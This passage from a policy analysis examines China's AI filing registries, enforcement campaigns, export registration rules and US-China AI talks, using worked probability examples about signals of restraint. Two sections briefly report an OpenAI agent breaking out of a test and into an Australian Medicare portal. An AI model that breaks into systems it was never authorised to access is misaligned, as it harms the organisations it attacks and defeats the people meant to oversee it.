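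The second filing usually takes two to five months, according to Qian, and a company can submit a model only after finishing its development. Suppose a Chinese company began the invented model's 90-day training run on 1 March and submitted the model on 1 July. The filing would probably go through between September and December. If the company also planned to sell the model in Europe, it would have had to notify the European Commission by 15 February. A foreign government that relied on the Chinese list would learn of the model at least six months after the run began, when that government could probably already use the model.

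### The public entry and the hidden file

The CAC published its first 30 algorithm filings in August 2022, and they contained little that an outsider could not have guessed. Sheehan and Du give the entry for "hot search", the list of trending topics on the social network Weibo. It explains that the algorithm adds up a topic's popularity in searches, discussions and sharing, then multiplies the total by an "interaction rate coefficient". As a formula, that is

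score = (search + discussion + sharing) × interaction rate

The entry does not explain how Weibo measures any of these quantities.

The two researchers learned more from the registry's instruction manual, which anyone could download. Its screenshots showed the forms companies had to fill in, including some that never appear in the public entries. The table combines their findings with Trivium China's list of published fields and Bit Wise's list of attachments.

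| Information | Can the public see it? | Does the regulator receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the product and its owner, province, approval date | Yes | Yes |
| Brief description of what it does | Usually | Yes |
| Names and sources of the training datasets | No | Yes |
| Whether it uses biometric or other personal data | No | Yes |
| Security self-assessment | No | Yes |
| Blocked keywords and test questions | No | Yes, for public generative AI |
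| Training compute and planned training runs | No | Not among the known requirements |

Sheehan and Du could not see every form. The manual mentions sections on "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism" but doesn't show them, so the regulator may receive more than the table lists. Sheehan and Du found no sign that companies had to hand over their code.

The newer list of generative AI services gives just as little detail. For example, the entry for a mathematics model made by the education company TAL has the filing number Beijing-MathGPT-20231016. The city, name and date in that number are much of what the public learns about the model.

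Officials may not fully understand what they receive, either. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, had to explain their algorithms to the CAC using metaphors and simplified language. The meeting took place in the registry's first year, and officials have handled thousands of filings since.

### Registration or licence

Scholars disagree about how much control registration gives the CAC, and Bit Wise quotes two of them. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers as saying that many AI companies only have to register their security assessments with the CAC's local offices and do not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the study of the manual, argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding their acceptance until a model satisfied them.

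The lawyers' accounts mostly support Sheehan on public chatbots. Officials test these models before launch, sometimes over several rounds, and can keep a model offline by not accepting its filing. No company formally fails, because it can always adjust its model and try again. The CAC publishes only the successes. It had announced 190 by August 2024, but outsiders don't know how many companies were still waiting or had given up.

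Zhang's description fits the older algorithm filing better, and perhaps the applications that now register locally. It may have become more accurate since those interviews. One lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering reserving the thorough procedure for riskier models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to lower companies' costs.

If the second filing is a licence in practice, it burdens companies far more than Biden's reporting rule would have, which ought to make it a stronger signal. A leading developer could lose much of its advantage over competitors by waiting two to five months to launch, whereas the American rule would have taken about two months of one employee's time.

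But a racing government might accept this burden as readily as a restrained one. The insiders whom Bit Wise interviewed all expected the tests to concentrate on what a model says, especially about politics. The Chinese government wants to control what models say whether or not it is racing, so the rule should barely change a rival's belief in Chinese restraint. The wait also delays only the launch, so a company can start its next training run while officials are still testing the last model.

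The delay counts against the belief that Beijing will let nothing slow its AI companies. Beijing has slowed them for a goal it cares about, but a foreign government would still need evidence that it cares as much about the dangers of very powerful AI.

### What outsiders have learned from the list

Each public entry contains little information, but researchers have learned a good deal by studying thousands of them. Trivium China found that organisations with ties to the state owned about 22% of the 3,739 generative tools on the two lists in April 2025. Qian's later study also found private companies in the lead. State-owned telephone companies, universities and hospitals had filed models too, mostly for narrow purposes such as answering patients' or bank customers' questions.

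Qian uses these findings to dispute the common view that the Chinese government is leading a sprint towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Most leading Chinese developers had filed products for particular markets, such as online shopping, office work and entertainment. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which focus on large general-purpose models and whose founders talk publicly about AGI, were in the minority.

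If American officials accepted this account, they might worry less about a coordinated Chinese project. The trouble is that the registry would look much the same if such a project existed. Suppose a rival gives a 40% chance that China has a secret project to build far more powerful AI, and thinks that the project would have put a product on the public list only 10% of the time. Searching the list and finding nothing would lower the rival's estimate to

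(0.40 × 0.90) / (0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60) ≈ 38%

The wide variety of products may also partly reflect how the registry counts them. It usually records a family of models once, when the developer first files it. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share an entry, even though R1's release in January 2025 startled the industry worldwide. Qian points out that developers spent much of 2025 improving models they had already filed, and that almost none of that work appears in the registry. A company that files ten shopping tools and one general-purpose model therefore looks like a shopping company, even if it spends most of its money on that model.

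The number of entries a company has in the registry is a poor guide to its ability. Alibaba and its affiliates had 66 in April 2025, while DeepSeek had three. Local governments also distort the count by paying companies to file. Dozens of cities offer 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) per filing, and local officials then cite the totals as a sign of innovation. A foreign analyst who used the growth in filings to measure how fast China is advancing would partly be measuring these subsidies.

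### What the entries show about training

The registry's published fields don't include a model's training compute, the developer's plans for its next run, or the results of tests for dangerous abilities. The closest indicator is a label that separates tools for business customers from tools for consumers. Trivium China treats the business label as a rough sign of more advanced work, but 1,104 entries had that label in April 2025, far too many to help a rival identify the handful of companies able to carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP.

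A single registry entry can also cover a model family as its models get larger. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a family first filed in 2023 could by 2026 include a model trained with 125 times as much compute. In Europe, the company would have to file a separate notice for the new model if it crossed the threshold.

The hidden files might be more useful. Sheehan and Du think the security self-assessment could cover the misuse of generative AI, although they could not see what it required. The list of training datasets would help a reader estimate D, the number of tokens in the compute formula, if it gave the datasets' sizes. The reader would still need the number of parameters, and no foreign government has access to the files.

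The registry could be more useful as groundwork. Companies are already used to a legal duty to file with the CAC, which has offices in every province and gets test accounts on models before their launch. Sheehan and Du saw the registry as a base on which officials could build further demands, much as China tightened its control of the internet step by step. The CAC could add training compute to the form, or questions about biological weapons to its tests. It would have more trouble extending the duty to models that never reach the public, because the current rules apply only to services.

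### What the registry shows about enforcement

A defender of the registry can argue that its contents matter less than the fact that companies obey it. If Beijing agreed to limit large training runs, foreign governments would want to know whether it could make Chinese companies comply, and the registry provides several years of evidence.

Enforcement became much more visible in 2026. In April the CAC began a four-month campaign against abuses of AI. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息*, a Hong Kong news report, lists failure to file first among the campaign's targets. By the end of the first phase, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* (2026). Huawei added a check for filings to its app store.

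Enforcement also reached large companies. In late April the CAC had local officials summon the operators of three ByteDance products that had not properly labelled AI-generated content. The officials ordered corrections, issued warnings and punished the staff responsible, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* (2026) reports. The European Commission and California had no comparable record of penalties under their new AI rules.

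The figure of 14,000 also suggests that many companies had been breaking the rules. It is more than six times the roughly 2,200 services and applications on the CAC's two generative AI lists, though officials acted against many of the 14,000 products for reasons other than a missing filing.

Public products are unusually easy to police. The CAC requires an app to display the name and filing number of the model it uses, so a customer, a competitor or an app store can notice if either is missing. A training run inside a data centre has no customers who could make a similar check. The subsidies also complicate the evidence, because some companies file because a city pays them to. A limit on training would offer no such reward, and cities that now compete for AI companies might be reluctant to enforce it.

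Even perfect enforcement would leave a rival unsure whether Beijing wanted to keep an agreement on training. Let w be the chance that it would want to, and a the chance that it could make its companies obey. The chance that the agreement holds is then w × a. The table shows how that chance changes if the registry's record raises a from 60% to 90%.

| Chance that Beijing wants to keep the agreement (w) | Agreement holds if a is 60% | Agreement holds if a is 90% |
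|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 27% |
| 80% | 48% | 72% |

A rival that slows down only at 50% would change its behaviour in the second row but not in the first. The registry therefore matters most to a government that already trusts China's intentions but worries that Beijing has too little control over its companies. American officials who distrust Beijing tend to worry about its intentions instead, and may see a government that controls its companies well as more dangerous.

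### Rules of 2025 and 2026 that come closer to frontier risk

China has added rules that deal with accidents and research as well as public speech. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a Chinese-language legal review, covers three from 2025. In October, legislators amended the Cybersecurity Law to add an article that supports AI development but also stresses ethics and risk monitoring. The article states general policy and does not require developers to report training runs.

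In September a national standards committee published a guide to emergencies in generative AI services. It sorts incidents into four levels of severity and specifies when companies should alert the authorities immediately. Its examples of serious incidents are large data leaks and outputs that gravely violate "core socialist values". An AI agent that broke out of a test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, might count because of the harm it caused, but the guide appears to have been written with chatbots in mind.

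The third measure, a draft from August 2025, comes closer to covering what rivals fear because it applies to research. The industry ministry and other agencies proposed detailed ethics reviews for AI projects, with a second review by outside experts for projects on a special list, such as the development of highly autonomous decision-making systems. A project could need approval before it had any users. But the list is based on a project's purpose, so a very large run to train a general-purpose model might not need the second review.

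Rules on AI that imitates human companions also took effect in July 2026. That month China's planning agency said it was speeding up work on a general AI law, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Some Chinese advocates want to borrow California's duty to publish safety policies, and such a law could include it.

The first Chinese filing tied to training compute came from the trade authorities. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) that a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of several tests, including training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP (the figure Biden and California chose),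 a size of at least 2 trillion parameters, or a world-leading level of ability.

The parameter test could catch models well below the compute threshold. Many large models are "sparse", meaning that they use only some of their parameters to process each token, and only those count in the compute formula. Take an invented model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens. Its training compute is

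6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is about an eighth of the compute threshold, but the model would need a licence because of its size. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names two Chinese models that have reached 2 trillion parameters, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max.

The licences were only a proposal, open for comment until 15 November, but a temporary duty to register exports took effect at once. A company must register before it sells one of the listed technologies abroad, licenses it to foreign users or passes control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no earlier revision of the list with such a duty, and infers that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. Registration seems quick. By 23 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax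 had registered the open release and foreign licensing of some of their models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*, a Singaporean report that cites Chinese state media.

The Commerce Ministry said that it wanted to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control". Some of the proposed bans fit that aim. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Akin, lists a ban on AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure or defence systems. But the ban would apply only to exports and would not stop companies from developing this technology for use in China. A government racing ahead on AI would have at least as much reason to keep its best hacking tools at home as one showing restraint.

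The duty to register also does not cover the models that rivals can observe least. A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and uses it only in China does not have to register it. If the company offers the weights worldwide, it must register, but foreign laboratories can then download the model and test it themselves. Beijing would probably need a different law to require notice when training starts, because the export list is based on its foreign-trade legislation.

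## How governments and firms have read each other's reporting rules

Governments and AI companies have been able to react to one another's reporting rules since 2022, but none seems to have said publicly that another side's rule made it more trusting or led it to slow down.

That silence proves little, because a government that felt reassured would seldom have a reason to say so. Saying so might weaken its position in negotiations and give critics at home something to attack. Outsiders could also miss a small slowdown. If the largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer that postponed its next run by two months would be using about 24% less compute at any given date than planned. Epoch's estimates of compute from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so they would not reveal the delay. A two-year halt would be hard to miss, though, and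 neither the United States nor China has made one.

### China's view of American rules

The US and Chinese governments had a chance to compare their rules in May 2024, at their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva. Biden's order was in force, and the US Commerce Department had sent developers its compulsory survey less than four months earlier. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) lists both the Commerce Department and the CAC, which runs China's registry, among the participants. Each side described how it saw the risks of AI and what it was doing to govern them.

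In its account of the meeting, as Pakistan Today reports it, the Chinese foreign ministry objects to US "restrictions and suppression" of China in AI but does not mention the American reporting requirement. Some Chinese experts called the meeting a positive sign but said the United States had to give up its technological protectionism.

A reporting rule therefore reaches Beijing together with other evidence about the United States, some of which points the other way. In the first example, adopting a rule raised a rival's belief in the other government's restraint from 30% to 41%. Suppose that racing governments also restrict chip sales to their rivals 90% of the time, and restrained ones 45% of the time. A rival that sees both the rule and the restrictions would believe in restraint with a probability of

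(0.24 × 0.45) / (0.24 × 0.45 + 0.35 × 0.90) ≈ 26%

This is slightly lower than the 30% it started with, even though the rule itself was good news.

It is unclear how officials in Beijing read the repeal of Biden's order in January 2025 or Trump's order of June 2026. American specialists disagreed about what the June order signalled. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, is a set of comments from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. In it, Nitansha Bansal sees a possible turn towards "AI innovation with caution". Jen Roberts expects the classified tests of models' hacking abilities to give the US government a "significant intelligence advantage" that will affect how it attacks as well as how it defends itself. Kit Conklin likes the order partly because it keeps American AI ahead of China's. A Chinese defence planner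 who read all three would probably prepare for the US advantage that Roberts expects.

The day after the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and promised customers access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, consider the timing deliberate. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the ban, so the ban can only have affected its marketing and perhaps its release date. Still, its response fits the worry that a rival will exploit a restriction for commercial gain instead of copying it.

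### Private laboratories as part of the state

Chinese readers may also distinguish less between American companies and their government than the people who write reporting rules assume. Patell and Guest quote a 2025 study by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers connected AlphaGo with American state power even though its developer, DeepMind, was a London laboratory with an American owner.

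The researchers' view had some basis, since a government can use a company's technology without owning the company. Patell and Guest point out that contractors make many American weapons, and that in 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million.

Even so, military researchers have a professional interest in finding threats, and Xiao's evidence is about a Go program from years before Biden's order. Diplomats or economic officials in Beijing may view a reporting requirement differently.

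### Imitation of an institution

China has copied one kind of American and British AI institution, the AI safety institute, though it does not collect filings. The United Kingdom and the United States founded theirs after an international summit in 2023. In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs its origins from interviews and Chinese documents.

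The British and American institutes test models, while the Chinese association mainly represents China in international discussions. It does not appear to have its own testing programme, although some of its member organisations do. It places no binding safety duties on developers. Singer and colleagues think the experts behind it are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the Chinese government probably backs it mostly to have a voice in global talks.

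An American official could read the association as a sign of concern or as mimicry, because it places no burden on China's developers and a government racing to build AI would also want a seat at international meetings. It does show that ideas about AI safety can spread between rivals without a treaty. But by the time the association opened, the United States had repealed its own reporting requirement.

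### America's view of Chinese rules

In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier version of his AI order, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, calls competition with China the constant refrain of Americans who oppose AI regulation. Their argument assumes that Chinese companies advance quickly without rules of their own.

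Sheehan replies that for four years China has had the most extensive and burdensome AI rules in the world. Before releasing a public chatbot, for example, a company must ask the model thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, and the model must answer at least 90% of them "correctly". The rules slowed companies down at first. Some waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

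During the same four years, China largely caught up with the United States. Sheehan does not credit the rules for this. He thinks that researchers, capital and computing power matter much more than regulation, and that American companies have since regained some of their advantage for the same reasons. He also thinks Chinese regulators became more reasonable as they gained experience with the technology.

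China's rules appear to have done little to slow its best companies. That should encourage Americans who fear that any regulation would lose them the race, and it makes the rules attractive as a model for American policy. But it also makes the rules a weak signal that China would hold back, because a government intent on racing could adopt them without slowing down much.

American readers also disagree about what China's rules require. Matt Petit, another contributor to deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, writes that the CAC analyses and approves a model's initial code. Sheehan and Du, in their 2022 study of the older registry, found no sign that companies had to hand over code. The requirements may have changed since then, or one of these accounts may be wrong, and outsiders cannot tell which from the filings. Petit also writes that the Chinese government pushes approved models quickly into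 industry, which makes approval look like part of a plan to compete.

Some Americans also have a reason not to be reassured by China's rules. Politicians and companies that oppose new American rules lose a useful argument if they admit that China has strict ones. Even if the Chinese rules addressed rivals' fears much more directly, they could still make little impression on these opponents.

### One set of chip orders, two explanations

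Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the registry's roughly 700 filings as further evidence against the idea that China leaves AI unregulated. But they find the clearest evidence in Beijing's response to Nvidia's H200 chip. After the US government allowed limited sales of the H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying it, although it was better than the Chinese chips they could get. They argue that a country racing all-out towards AGI would not turn down the better chip.

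Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has noticed the same lack of orders and attributes it to China's wish to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also says that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using.

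Both explanations can be right, because a country can compete without going as fast as it can. Suppose an American official starts with the beliefs in the second column of this table. The third column gives a made-up probability that China would discourage purchases of the H200 in each case.

| What China may be doing | Belief before | Chance it discourages purchases | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
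| Sprinting to AGI with any chips it can get | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Racing over many years with its own chips | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Holding back | 20% | 60% | 30% |

The evidence nearly rules out a sprint, as Graylin and Rosenwasser say it should. But the official still thinks a long race is twice as likely as restraint, and so would not slow down if that required believing restraint was at least 50% likely.

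American companies, like American politicians, have cited China as a reason not to slow down. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argued together at the World Economic Forum that they could not slow down because China would not. In June 2026 Amodei endorsed binding tests before release and a government power to block unsafe models. Graylin and Rosenwasser comment that if he had been waiting for China to be cautious, it already was. They offer no evidence that Chinese rules changed his mind, and China's rules on generative AI were nearly three years old by then.

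### Promises between companies

Companies can respond to each other's public promises, but not to each other's confidential filings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to the Indian news site ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and said that Meta had already delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

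Altman knew what Anthropic had promised, so he could offer the same. He could not have responded this way to a filing, because he would never have seen it. But a company can admit evaluators without slowing its training, and after promising to admit them, it gives up little until they arrive.

In one version of Katzke and Futerman's example, a company had to be about 67% sure that its competitor would hold back before it was better off holding back too. Suppose Anthropic starts out 50% sure that OpenAI will hold back, and thinks a competitor willing to hold back would match its promise 80% of the time and an unwilling one 50% of the time. Altman's reply would then make Anthropic only about 62% sure. Suppose also that a willing competitor would give evaluators real access for a year 90% of the time, and an unwilling one 30% of the time. If OpenAI gave that access, Anthropic's confidence would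 rise to about 83%.

Other companies matter too. If Anthropic were 83% sure that OpenAI would hold back but only 40% sure that Meta would, the chance that both would hold back would be about 33%, assuming the two decisions were independent. Zuckerberg's dissent could therefore matter as much as Altman's promise. Meta has also sent mixed messages. Two weeks after Zuckerberg's remarks, it signed the White House accord. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI as experts warn of wider risks* reports that in November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay urging researchers to leave the "default path" and warning about the loss of human control.

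### The Medicare break-in

A report to a regulator reaches a foreign government only if someone passes it on. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

It is unclear whether any US authority knew about the break-in before Australia did. None of the federal AI measures in force that summer required OpenAI to report it to a US authority. California's law would have required a report only if the break-in met its narrow definition of a critical safety incident, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect.

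A stricter reporting deadline that started at discovery could not have shortened the 44 or more days in which OpenAI did not know about the break-in. Under New York's 72-hour deadline, a regulator would have heard between 4 August and 3 September, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. If the regulator had passed this on at once, Australia would have learned of the break-in 7 to 37 days sooner. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report could have come as late as 15 September, after OpenAI had told Australia.

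A rival would have less reason than Australia, an American ally, to expect a prompt call, unless the two governments had agreed in advance on when to make one. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation* that the United States and China would each first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to tell each other about. He thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger.

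Suppose that a company notices such a break-in 70% of the time, reports it to its government 80% of the time, and the government warns the other country 60% of the time. The warning then gets through in

0.70 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 34%

of cases. A strict domestic rule that raised the second figure to 95% would raise the total only to about 40%. This supports the argument that filings are groundwork for later agreements, but governments would still have to want to share what they learned.

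### The US–China dialogue of 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little cooperation had followed a 2024 agreement that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, suggested that the new talks could cover AI's effects on society, such as youth unemployment, and leave chip exports to other meetings.

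Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September during trade talks in the United States. Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents and to hold the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek trade report, notes that the two sides did not specify which incidents would count or what information they would share.

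Neither government's public agenda includes reporting of training runs. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent listed warnings about incidents, human control, and an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026, by the Russian state outlet Sputnik). iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report of the same speech, also mentions incident warnings and testing but not training runs. Testing before release starts with a finished model, so a government could take part fully in such an exchange without telling the other side that a much larger run was under way.

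Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

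The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November. No news report seems to have confirmed that it took place. The two sides may have met quietly or postponed it. A short delay in confirmation would not be unusual, since China's Commerce Ministry announced the September session at a regular press conference after the trade talks had ended.

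Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that a warning channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and he proposes that the United States and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks September's modest results may be near the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

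If the United States and China agreed to exchange filings on training runs, they would also have to decide who should receive them. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. That leaves direct exchange between the two governments, through a dialogue that has so far been part of their trade talks.
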